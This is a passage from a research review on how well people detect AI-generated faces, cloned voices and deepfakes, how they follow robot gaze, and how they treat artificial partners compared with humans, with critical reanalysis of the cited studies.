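Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 young adults 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants called 74% of the photographs real but only 43% of the generated faces, so the reversal that Miller and colleagues had found did not appear. Their accuracy was 65% and their d′ was 0.85. People who said they relied on skin smoothness did better, although that cue had been nearly useless with StyleGAN2.

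In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 participants scored even higher, correctly judging 85% of the time whether a portrait was a real photograph or had been generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. However, two-thirds of the pictures in the pool were generated. If the trials had the same mix, someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 67%, which makes the result less impressive.

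Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age among participants using phones and 0.2 among those using computers. Participants chose their own device, so the smaller screen may not be the cause of the steeper decline on phones.

In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), psychologist Amy Dawel warns that experience with ChatGPT or DALL·E gives people false confidence, because the most advanced face generators produce more realistic faces. The study she was discussing used StyleGAN2, which is older than ChatGPT. Evidently, a specialised face generator can produce more realistic faces than a newer general-purpose one, especially when researchers discard the specialised generator's visibly flawed pictures. Differences in generators and picture selection may also explain why large studies disagree so much. *What you see is not what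 you get anymore* (2025) cites one study whose 50,444 participants were right about three-quarters of the time, and another whose 3,002 participants scored slightly below 50% on images.

People do not necessarily trust a face less because it looks less real. McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* that faces made by diffusion models were less photo-realistic, but participants rated them as more trustworthy than real faces, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

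### Talent, training and confidence

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) found that 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% at spotting generated faces, but outperformed a group of motivated, high-performing volunteers by only 7%. About half of their apparent advantage may therefore come from motivation or general ability. The reported effect size of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 65% of the time.

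Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tried five minutes of training with faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Participants saw flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then practised on ten faces with feedback. Separate groups took the test with and without training:

| | Untrained | Trained |
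|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants, d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary online participants, accuracy with a real and a generated face side by side | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, same side-by-side test | 54% | 64% |

Training therefore raised ordinary people's accuracy only to the level of chance. Trained participants also spent much longer on each face, so some of the improvement may have come from looking more carefully.

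Evidence from other training studies is mixed. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy improved whether people were taught about flaws, shown the generation process or both. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bray and colleagues in which three kinds of training brought no reliable improvement. Some training also makes people more suspicious of every face without making them better at telling real faces from artificial ones. Teaching people to look for middle teeth is unlikely to help for long, because better generators will not produce that flaw.

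Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when people rely on misleading cues. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, people who made more errors on generated faces were more confident (a correlation of 0.39), whereas Kim and Kim's more confident participants were more accurate. Both results could be explained if confident people apply their cues most consistently, which would make them more accurate on ChatGPT portraits but less accurate on StyleGAN2 faces.

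### Cloned voices

The voice studies used recordings, usually of a single sentence, and listeners could not ask the speaker anything.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of artificial voice with recordings of 40 real speakers. Generic voices matched a requested age, gender and accent. Clones imitated particular speakers, using about four minutes of recorded speech from each. One group of 50 people heard real and generic voices, a second group of 50 heard real voices and clones, and a third group of 50 heard all three. Ivory and colleagues later played the real voices and the clones to the same 172 people who had judged their faces.

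| Comparison with real voices | Artificial voices called human | Real voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan, generic voices only | 41% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Lavan, clones only | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Lavan, generic voices in the mixed group | 39% | 72% | about 0.9 |
| Lavan, clones in the mixed group | 70% | 72% | 0.13 |
| Ivory, clones only | 49% | 56% | 0.20 |

People could usually tell a generic artificial voice from a real one, but were barely better than chance with cloned voices. The clones date from 2024, so current ones are probably no easier to detect. The figure of 0.9 was calculated from the percentages because the published value of 2.93 does not fit them.

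Lavan and colleagues played the same real voices to every group of listeners. Listeners called 81% of these voices human when the artificial voices were generic, but only 62% when they were clones. The share of fakes that people accept therefore doesn't capture all the harm a convincing clone can do, because it can also make people doubt a real caller.

Participants also rated how trustworthy and dominant the voices sounded before learning that some were artificial. Generic voices scored higher than real ones on trustworthiness (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much higher on dominance (58.1 against 40.4). As with diffusion faces, the voices that were easier to identify as artificial did not seem less trustworthy.

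The setting may also matter. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that, overall, AI voices did not pass as human more often than real ones. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), however, reports that people were more likely to rate trained AI voices as human in mindfulness exercises when the voices were unlabelled. People expect a calm, even delivery from a meditation recording, though it might sound odd in conversation.

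Ivory and colleagues found that listeners who paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, even though Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from both the real and the artificial recordings. Listeners may have noticed traces of the editing, or the result may be due to chance, since eight cues were tested. The finding is weak support for advising people to listen for breaths on the phone.

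Scores on the face task barely predicted scores on the voice task, explaining only about 2% of the variation. But most people were close to guessing on voices, so their voice scores were mostly noise, which can hide a real connection. Confidence did not predict accuracy with voices either, and if anything was slightly misleading.

### Recorded video and live figures

Most of the evidence on moving faces comes from recorded deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. Kim and Kim summarise two older studies. Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that people could not reliably detect deepfakes, and that neither raising their awareness nor paying them for correct answers helped. Groh and colleagues (2022) found that people recognised real videos more accurately than fakes and tended to answer "real".

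*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the same ordering in a study called FakeET, where viewers were most accurate on real videos and least accurate on difficult deepfakes. The high scores on real videos may come from the same habit of answering "real". Super-recognisers are better than other people at identifying generated photographs, but they had no advantage in an earlier deepfake study that Gray and colleagues cite.

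*A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011) examined live interaction, where a figure has to react to the other person, using an animated on-screen character that responded to the participant's gaze. Over six exchanges, the character looked at the same object as the participant between zero and six times, and the participant then judged whether a person or a computer controlled it. The researchers also described the supposed partner as naive, cooperative or competitive, because a competitive person might look away on purpose.

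However, a computer controlled the character every time, so the experiment can show which behaviour people regard as human, but not how well they tell humans from programs. In studies of recorded deepfakes, viewers can't ask the person on screen to turn their head or answer an unexpected question. Neither kind of study measures how accurately people can identify a modern avatar on a live video call.

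### A robot with a human's timing

A robot is visibly artificial, but people may not know whether a person or a program is controlling it. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested whether people could tell from the timing of button presses alone. Two participants sat in separate rooms, each beside an iCub, a child-like humanoid robot. Each participant shared a Simon task with their robot, in which players press buttons in response to one feature of a picture while ignoring its position on the screen. Sometimes the participant in the other room controlled the robot's presses live, and sometimes a program did.

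According to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, researchers first measured the speed and accuracy of people's responses, then programmed the robot with slight variations on the average profile. The robot's reaction times stayed within the human range, but their distribution had a different shape from people's. Human reaction times usually cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses. A program can match the overall spread without reproducing that tail.

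When the program controlled the robot, participants identified this correctly 50% of the time, according to the news site Inverse. They did better than chance when a human controlled it. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the robot passed their nonverbal Turing test and that people are sensitive to signs of humanness.

Although the program passed, participants had some ability to tell it apart from a person, since they answered "human" half the time for the program and more than half the time for a person. If they had recognised the person 60% of the time, for example, d′ would be about 0.25, which is small.

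Human-like variation probably made the program harder to recognise, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. The program's timing always varied within a human range but never followed the shape of a human distribution, and a live partner may also slow down after a mistake or adjust to the other player. Earlier experiments described in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* used a starker contrast, in which a robot pointed or looked at a target either after a fixed delay or with timing taken from a person's key presses. A fuller test would vary the range and the shape separately and include a perfectly regular robot for comparison.

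Recognising an artificial body and recognising an artificial controller are therefore different tasks. Everyone could see that iCub was a machine, but they still had to guess whether a person or a program was controlling its button presses. On a video call, someone could correctly spot a generated face but wrongly conclude that no person is speaking through it. The iCub result also complicates Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates the robot. If people can detect even a faint trace of human timing, the operator may make the robot seem more human than software following the same script would.

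## Eye tracking and brain recordings: what holds attention

People who know that a robot is a machine may still watch its eyes and look where it looks. Much of the research on this comes from one laboratory at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa and uses one robot, iCub. Some results may therefore depend on iCub's prominent eyes and apply less well to other robots.

### The same eye movements on a human and a robot

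In *Mind the Eyes*, Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues (2021) compared a human and the robot iCub making the same eye movements. They filmed an actor's face while he read a text on a monitor, and again while he followed a dot around the screen. An eye tracker recorded his gaze position 600 times a second. They calculated the matching angles for iCub's eyes and drove its eye motors with the original timing. This gave them matching 14-second videos of the human and the robot.

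Ghiglino and colleagues regarded reading as intentional, because readers control where they look next, and dot-following as mechanistic, because someone following a dot only reacts to it. They placed a library, an eye doctor's room or an abstract pattern behind each face. Each participant saw all 48 videos five times, for a total of 240 trials. Participants pressed one key for reading and another for dot-following, as quickly as they could. They had seen examples beforehand and made mistakes in fewer than 1% of trials.

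Only 32 of the 53 recruits provided usable eye-tracking data. The tracker lost too much data from the other 21, who all wore glasses or contact lenses. Their exclusion probably had nothing to do with their attitudes to robots, but it left a small sample.

A fixation is a pause in which the eye rests on one spot before jumping to the next. Participants' fixations on the eye region were slightly longer for the human than for the robot, by about 12 milliseconds (95% interval 1 to 22). But when the human and the robot were reading, participants aimed a larger share of their fixations at the robot's eyes. With the human reader, they looked more at the rest of the face and the background.

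Participants also identified the behaviour faster in the robot. Ghiglino and colleagues describe this as true of both behaviours, but almost all of the advantage came from dot-following. In their model of log decision time, the robot's effect was −0.18 for dot-following and −0.18 + 0.17 = −0.01 for reading, which means decisions about the robot were about 16% faster for dot-following and 1% faster for reading. Decisions were slowest for the human following a dot. A few participants said afterwards that they were surprised to see a person behave "like a robot", so the human's unexpected behaviour may have slowed them down more than the robot sped them up.

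### Does human-like behaviour take less effort to process?

Ghiglino and colleagues conclude that people need less effort to interpret an artificial agent when its behaviour closely resembles a human's. Their best evidence is that participants recognised reading faster than dot-following in both the robot and the human.

However, both sets of eye movements came from the same man, reading in one case and following a dot in the other. Both behaviours are human, so the experiment compared purposeful and reactive behaviour rather than human-like and machine-like behaviour. The actor was no easier to interpret than the robot when reading and harder when following the dot, which counts against the idea that resemblance to a human saves effort.

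Reading may have a more recognisable pattern. The eyes take small steps along a line and then sweep back, so a viewer can identify reading after a line or two. Someone watching a person follow a dot may need to see several jumps before ruling out reading.

It may also be more familiar. Ghiglino and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 50 new participants online. They removed the backgrounds and added videos of the human and the robot watching films. Participants typed what they thought each one was doing, said whether the behaviour looked familiar, and rated how natural it was and how aware, focused and interested the human or robot seemed. The human scored higher than iCub on all four ratings, and reading scored higher than the other two behaviours. Reading raised the ratings of both the human and the robot, with no sign of a larger increase for either.

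Reading was also the behaviour participants found most familiar. Ghiglino and colleagues argue that familiarity can't fully explain the ratings, because statistical models based on who was moving and what they were doing predicted the ratings better than familiarity did. But participants could only answer "yes" or "no" to the familiarity question, so their answers didn't separate slightly familiar behaviours from very familiar ones. The other models could have picked up some of that difference.

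The two experiments used different people, so they also can't show whether those who found the robot easier to interpret were the ones who saw more awareness in it. The evidence supports only the conclusion that people recognise purposeful eye movements quickly and see more awareness in a human or a robot that makes them.

### Interest, difficulty and long fixations

Ghiglino and colleagues interpret longer fixations as greater interest. But people also look longer at things that are hard to make out, as readers do with rare words.

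Difficulty could explain part of the result, since fixations were longer and decisions were slowest with the human. But if difficulty determined fixation length, fixations should have been longer for dot-following than for reading, and there was no reliable difference. Interest fits the results somewhat better. Fixations on the human may also have been longer because human eyes have more fine detail to take in than a robot's.

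The setting affects what a long look means. In *I Can See It in Your Eyes*, more mutual gaze during a chat with a robot was associated with greater liking and less unease. People in a conversation can look away from a robot they dislike, as passers-by can in public places. Ghiglino's participants had their heads on a chinrest and needed to watch the eyes to do the task, so their gaze is weaker evidence of liking.

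An earlier experiment varied only the robot's eye movements. In *At first sight*, Ghiglino, Willemse and colleagues (2020) showed 34 people videos in which iCub moved its eyes from side to side for ten seconds and then turned its head. They estimated the duration of a human eye movement as 37 milliseconds plus 2.7 for each degree, which gives 199 milliseconds for iCub's 60-degree movements. In one version, each movement took 200 milliseconds. In another, the duration varied around 200 milliseconds, and in a third, the movements were slower and also varied in duration. They changed the pauses between movements separately. The table shows the results for movement time.

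| | Fixed, 200 ms | Human range, 100–300 ms | Slow, 300–500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness rating, 0 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.25 |
| Average fixation on the eyes | 439 ms | 460 ms | 428 ms |
| Share of looking time spent on the eyes | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| Number of fixations on the eyes | 20.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Trials in which people followed the head turn | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.6% |

Each version scored highest on at least one measure. Ghiglino and colleagues conclude that human-range movement is the most engaging, because fixations lasted longest in that version. They interpret the greater number of fixations in the fixed version as a sign that people were scanning something unnatural. But the fixed version was the most engaging if engagement is measured by the share of time people spent looking at the eyes. And fixations in the human-range version were reliably longer than those in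 the slow version, but not reliably longer than those in the fixed one.

The ratings are also puzzling, because participants found the slow movements more human-like than those at human speed. Many described the slower movements as more natural, and some called the faster ones "glitchy". Ghiglino and colleagues suggest that people's conscious ideas about human movement differ from what attracts their attention automatically. A simpler explanation may be that iCub kept its head still, whereas people normally turn their heads to look 60 degrees to the side. The movement may therefore have looked wrong at any speed, but less so when slow.

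### When people follow a robot's gaze

Gaze cueing is a way of measuring whether people's attention moves to where someone else looks. A face looks left or right, and a target such as a letter then appears on one side. The participant has to identify the target and can ignore the face. The effect is a difference between two average response times:

gaze-cueing effect = time when the target is elsewhere − time when the target is where the face looked

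If people take 520 milliseconds to respond when the target appears on the side opposite the gaze, and 500 when it appears on the side the gaze points to, the effect is 20 milliseconds. A positive effect means their attention moved with the gaze. Many psychologists have regarded this as a reflex because it can happen even when the target usually appears on the opposite side. According to *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, the effect is strongest when the target appears 100 to 300 milliseconds after the gaze shift and typically disappears after about a second.

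A robot's gaze cues people's attention less reliably than a human's does. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes experiments by Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues in which a robot's face cued attention, but less than a human face did. The review attributes the difference more to how much people saw the face as having a mind than to its physical features. In autistic participants, the robot's face had the larger effect. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) casts more doubt on robot gaze cueing, citing evidence that a robot's gaze cues attention only after the robot has made eye contact.

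In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018) tested this with a physical iCub robot between two screens. In some blocks of trials, the robot used its cameras to find the participant's eyes and looked at them. In others, it looked down. It then turned its head towards one of the screens, and a V or a T appeared on either that screen or the other. The analysis included 33 participants in each of the two experiments. Brackets give 95% intervals.

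| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter appeared where iCub looked | 50% of trials | 25% of trials |
| Time from gaze shift to letter | 1,000 ms | 500 ms |
| Cueing after eye contact | 29.5 ms (15.2 to 43.8) | −4.7 ms (−15.4 to 6.0) |
| Cueing without eye contact | 6.2 ms (−9.8 to 22.1) | 9.2 ms (1.2 to 17.2) |
| Engagement rating with eye contact | 7.10 | 6.14 |
| Engagement rating without eye contact | 5.84 | 5.65 |

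The first experiment supports the idea that a robot has to make eye contact first, but the second contradicts it. Kompatsiari and colleagues explain both results by combining a quick reflex with slower, more deliberate control. In the second experiment, the letter appeared while the reflex was still active, so people followed the gaze when there had been no eye contact. In the first, the letter appeared after a full second, when the reflex had faded. On this account, eye contact made people treat the gaze as a social signal. They followed it when doing so didn't hurt their performance, and held back when it usually pointed to the wrong screen.

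This explanation fits all four results, but the second experiment changed several things at once. The robot's gaze was right less often, the letter appeared sooner, and eye contact lasted 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Any of these changes might have caused the reversal. The evidence for the reflex is also weak, because the interval around the 9-millisecond effect starts just above zero.

Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) report in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* that a version of the task gave similar results with another iCub in Singapore. They also describe experiments with pictures of the robot on a screen, where gaze cueing appeared whether or not the robot seemed to make eye contact. Eye contact may therefore matter more with a physical robot, which can find and look at a person's eyes.

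### Eye contact, engagement and slower decisions

A robot can make people feel engaged without getting them to look where it looks. Participants in both of Kompatsiari's experiments felt more engaged when iCub looked at them, even in the second, where eye contact did not make them follow its gaze. Those who felt most engaged did not show larger gaze-cueing effects.

In *It's in the Eyes* (Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues, 2021), most participants also found the robot more human-like when it made eye contact, regardless of how well its gaze predicted the target. These ratings may be somewhat inflated. In the 2018 experiments, people experienced both versions and rated their engagement after every block, so many could probably guess which version the researchers expected them to prefer. Marchesi and colleagues report that people's fixations on iCub's face were longer during eye contact, an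 eye-tracking result that is harder to explain in this way.

A face that holds attention can also draw it away from other things. In *Interaction With Social Robots*, 15 autistic children and 15 typically developing children, most of them around four or five, watched videos of a human and a robot looking at objects. Both groups showed more interest in the robot's face than in the human's, but spent a smaller share of their time on the object when the robot, rather than the human, was looking at it. That would be a disadvantage in a robot meant to teach children the names of things.

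EEG recordings also suggest that eye contact uses up some of people's attention. Kompatsiari and colleagues found a different pattern of alpha activity after iCub made eye contact than after it looked away. Alpha activity is a brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second that researchers often link to the suppression of distractions. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* summarises the result as a sign that people suppressed irrelevant information less after eye contact. On this interpretation, they had less attention left for suppressing distractions because they were also monitoring the robot.

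In a study by Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues, forty people played Chicken against the robot iCub. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or keep going. The best choice depends on what the opponent will do, so players have a reason to think about the robot's plans. Players took longer to decide when iCub looked at them than when it looked away, even though its gaze was irrelevant to the task.

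IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* gives two possible reasons for the delay. Players may have thought harder about the robot's choices, or they may have needed effort to ignore its stare. The difference matters for design because extra thought about an opponent might improve a decision, while effort spent ignoring a stare is wasted. IIT suggests that a robot's social signals could distract people in factories or air traffic control. The study compared only two directions of the robot's gaze, so it does not show whether a human opponent's stare would slow people down more.

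### Beliefs about who controls the gaze

People are usually more likely to believe that an agent's behaviour comes from a person if the agent looks human, so comparisons between a human and a robot mix the effects of appearance and belief. In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) separated the two by showing all participants the same animated woman. For half of the experiment, they told participants that her eye movements came from recordings of people, and for the other half, that they came from an AI system.

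In each trial, the avatar looked at one of three blocks, then at the participant or another block, and then at a block again. Participants gave her a block if they thought she was asking for one rather than only inspecting the blocks. The analysis included 125 people and excluded those who doubted what they had been told. The table shows how often participants gave her a block.

| Avatar's gaze | Believed AI | Believed human |
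|---|---|---|
| Eye contact, same block before and after | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Eye contact, different blocks | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| No eye contact, same block twice | 59.9% | 61.4% |
| No eye contact, three different blocks | 41.2% | 39.5% |

Her gaze had a large effect on how often people gave her a block, but it made almost no difference whether they believed an AI system or people had produced the movements. Averaged over the four rows, the rate was 69.0% when they believed it was an AI system and 68.9% when they believed it was people.

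Belief seems to have made little difference to how people read this avatar's gaze, although Hechler and colleagues emphasise that it mattered when the gaze was ambiguous (the two middle rows). They found a statistically significant interaction between belief and the two gaze cues, but the differences in those rows are only 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points. Neither difference is significant on its own, and the interaction disappears when each half of the experiment is analysed separately.

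Belief had more influence on opinions. Before each half, participants expected the human-based version to communicate better and to be easier and more enjoyable to deal with. After each half, their ratings of the two versions no longer differed. When they compared the two at the end, they slightly preferred the human-based version for its communication, pleasantness and naturalness, although the avatar had behaved identically in both. The average ratings ranged from 3.16 to 3.42, on a scale where 3 meant no preference.

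The manipulation was mild, though. Participants believed only that the movements had a human or an artificial source, and didn't think in either condition that a person was watching them and waiting for a block. Hechler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed an agent's gaze more when they believed that a human controlled it. Believing that somebody is there at that moment may matter more than believing that somebody once made the same movements.

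### How a robot's reputation changes its face

Beliefs about a robot's conduct had clearer effects. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people photographs of 36 real humanoid robots with roughly neutral expressions. Each robot came with an invented story. In one story, the robot taught social skills to autistic people. In another, it assembled orders in a warehouse, and in another, it reported children to the secret police. The researchers rotated the stories between robots, so differences in design could not explain the results.

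Before hearing the stories, participants saw no reliable difference between the groups of faces. Afterwards, ratings of facial expression on a seven-point scale fell by 0.64 for robots with negative stories, but rose by 0.63 for those with positive stories and by 0.51 for those with neutral ones. A story about an ordinary warehouse job therefore raised ratings almost as much as one about a good deed. Negative stories had a much larger effect on trust, lowering ratings by 3.4 points compared with neutral stories.

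People might have given these ratings only because they knew what answer the researchers expected. Maier and colleagues therefore repeated the study with EEG, using 18 of the robots. They averaged the brain's response to many presentations of the faces, which removes much of the unrelated activity and leaves a series of peaks and troughs. The final data came from 30 people, after the researchers excluded five others who strongly doubted the stories.

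| Stage of the response | Time after the face appeared | Usual interpretation | Negative compared with neutral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 76–116 ms | Basic visual processing | No reliable difference |
| N170 | 129–179 ms | Processing of faces | Stronger |
| Early posterior negativity | 220–350 ms | Fast emotional reaction | No reliable difference |
| Late positive potential | 408–608 ms | Fuller evaluation | Stronger |

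The change in the N170 is the most striking result, because the pictures were the same and only the stories differed. Maier and colleagues conclude that people literally see bad intentions in the robot's face. They also suggest that a negative story may make the brain treat the robot more as a face and less as an object. *Robot faces elicit responses intermediate to human faces and objects* makes this plausible, since it reports that brain responses to robot faces fall between those to human faces and those to objects. The N170 result alone can't show which explanation is right. Positive stories had the same effect as neutral ones at every stage, so people may also have paid more attention to robots with alarming histories.

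Maier and colleagues also argue that people react less emotionally to robots than to humans, because the stories did not change the early posterior negativity. This claim is less secure because the experiment included no human faces, so the comparison depends on earlier studies. The estimated effect on the early posterior negativity was −0.19 microvolts, in the same direction as the effect on the N170, and its 95% interval (−0.46 to 0.09) includes the −0.34 microvolts found for the N170. Many of the robots also had small mouths or none, and this stage of the response seems to be sensitive to mouths.

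Negative stories also made people see the robots' behaviour as more intentional. On a scale from −50 (mechanical) to 50 (intentional), robots with negative stories scored almost 10 points higher than those with neutral ones. People are also more likely to call another person's act deliberate if it has a bad outcome. Maier and colleagues warn that this tendency could lead people to blame a robot for harm when they should blame its makers or operators.

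### Automatic responses and responses that depend on belief

Some responses seem to depend on what people see and very little on what they believe. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes experiments in which participants had to open or close a hand when they saw a human hand or a robotic claw move. Seeing the opposite movement slowed their responses, and the human hand slowed them more than the claw did. Telling people that a robot controlled the human hand did not change this effect. Watching a humanoid robot's arm also disturbed people's own arm movements, but not when the researchers hid the robot's body under a cloth.

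Gaze cueing is partly automatic. In Kompatsiari's second experiment, people followed the robot's gaze when there had been no eye contact, even though this usually slowed them down. But beliefs can change gaze cueing. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* cites an experiment by Teufel and colleagues in which the effect depended on whether participants thought the person they were watching could see through a pair of goggles. In another experiment it cites, by Kawai, the effect occurred only when participants believed the person could see the place where the target might appear.

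Even a fast response can depend on what people believe. The stories about robots altered the N170 within 180 milliseconds, probably before people were aware of any judgement. People had already learned the stories, so their brains could use that knowledge as soon as the face appeared.

These results only partly fit the threshold model of social influence, which predicts that belief in a human partner strengthens deliberate responses but does not affect automatic ones. The interference from the human hand fits the prediction, since it stayed the same when people thought a robot was in control. But giving the avatar a block was a deliberate choice, and belief barely affected it, perhaps because nobody thought a person was there to receive the block. An earlier virtual-reality study that Hechler and colleagues cite tested the stronger belief that a human was controlling the agent. This belief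 made participants like both the agent and the interaction more, but barely changed how they used their own gaze.

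## Experiments comparing an artificial partner with a human one

Computers Are Social Actors implies that people treat an artificial partner much as they treat a human one. Some of its best-known evidence, such as the desert experiment with a computer teammate, comes from studies that had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether this is true.

### Politeness to a computer

People usually give kinder feedback about a teacher to the teacher's face than to someone else. In 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people show a computer the same courtesy. Their program, which had no face or voice and never called itself "I", presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test and told every participant that eight answers were right. It also praised its own teaching, to make the polite response obvious. Participants then rated the computer on 21 items, such as how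 friendly or competent it had been. Ten people gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room and ten on paper.

The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. This is a very large difference (*d* of about 1.6), but with so few people the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the two computer conditions with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers (*d* = −0.03, 95% interval roughly −0.37 to 0.31), so a small politeness effect is still possible, but not one close to the original result. Nass and colleagues had also found that ratings varied less from person to person on the same computer, which they took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar found no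 such difference in variation.

Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. In the early 1990s, a computer that commented on someone's answers was a novelty even to people who used computers every day. But the replication tested only an old technology, so it can't show that novelty made the difference. The original result may have been a fluke or a large overestimate, as results from ten people per group often are. Heyselaar's other examples don't fit the novelty explanation neatly either. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 as a familiar technology that failed to produce the effect, although conversation with software was far from routine then.

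Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now expect computers to share data. Participants may have assumed that what they told the second computer would be passed to the first, and been polite to both. Both averages were close to the "polite" 5.6 from 1994, which fits this idea, but comparing different students 30 years apart is weak evidence. Unless this explanation is right, the replication counts against the theory's original claim that everybody responds socially to computers regardless of experience.

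Experiments suggest that people make more social effort with partners they believe are human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz found that participants in scripted text conversations did more to establish a relationship if they believed their partner was human.

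People are still polite to robots in some ways. Coelho et al. (2026) had German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a person or a robot arm that could supposedly converse. With the robot, they used more direct commands and also more stock polite formulas. "Hand me the screw" would be a direct command, and "could you hand me the screw?" a stock polite formula. With a person, they asked for information more often and softened their requests in subtler ways.

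### The meta-analysis of matched partners

When people treat a robot worse than a person, it may be because the robot did a worse job. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a meta-analysis of 468 effect sizes from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. They included only studies in which the agent and the human had the same role and performed equally well, though their voices and looks could differ. Each participant dealt with one partner at a time.

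Matching makes the comparison fairer but limits what the results cover. Many of the agents followed fixed rules or had a hidden human operator, and no study of generative AI met the criteria. The averages therefore show how people treated artificial partners before language models became common, and those partners often performed better than the real software of the time could have.

The table gives six of the 23 responses that Zhou and colleagues analysed. Negative values mean a weaker or less favourable response to the agent. The last column shows how strongly the data support a difference or no difference.

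| Response | Studies | *g* | 95% interval | Bayesian evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 6,000 to 1 for a difference |
| Moral engagement | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 1,700 to 1 for a difference |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 41 to 1 for a difference |
| Subjective trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 2.8 to 1 for no difference |
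| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 13 to 1 for no difference |
| Social alignment | 22 | −0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 19 to 1 for no difference |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntarily helping or benefiting the partner, for example by sharing money. A *g* of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen person with a human partner would behave more generously than one with an artificial agent about 68% of the time. Moral engagement covers moral acts, intentions and feelings such as guilt. Social alignment covers taking the partner's advice, moving in sync with them and adjusting one's distance from them.

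Few studies measured prosocial behaviour and moral engagement, but their results are consistent. The share of variation between studies that is not due to chance (I²) was 22% for prosocial behaviour and zero for moral engagement. For likeability it was 88%, so the average of −0.35 is of little use for predicting the result for any particular agent.

Participants also rated agents as less competent (−0.46), even though the studies had matched the partners' performance. This looks like prejudice, although participants may have been rating general intelligence as well as performance on the task. They held agents less responsible for what happened (−0.51) and saw them as less capable of acting intentionally (−0.71).

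### Why the two trust results differ in strength

Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in either behavioural or subjective trust. The *p*-value alone does not show whether the effect is close to zero or the studies are too imprecise to measure it.

The confidence interval for behavioural trust excludes a gap of 0.2 in either direction, a size researchers conventionally call small. For subjective trust, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.01, so people may well trust agents slightly less than humans.

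The Bayes factor compares the two possibilities directly:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is a difference / probability of the data if there is none

The Bayes factor for behavioural trust was 0.077, so the data were about 13 times (1/0.077) as likely if there was no average difference as if there was one. Someone who started out thinking both possibilities equally likely should end up 93% sure that there is no difference. For subjective trust the factor was 0.358, so the data were only 2.8 times as likely if there was no difference, and the same person should end up about 74% sure. A Bayes factor depends on what size of difference the researchers consider plausible in advance, but Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other assumptions.

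Even if people trust agents and humans equally on average, they may not do so in every setting. The I² for behavioural trust was 61%. If the 18 studies were about equally precise, the true effects would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.22, and about 95% of them would lie between −0.45 and 0.41. People would then rely noticeably less on the agent in some settings and noticeably more in others.

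### Appearance, setting and imagined partners

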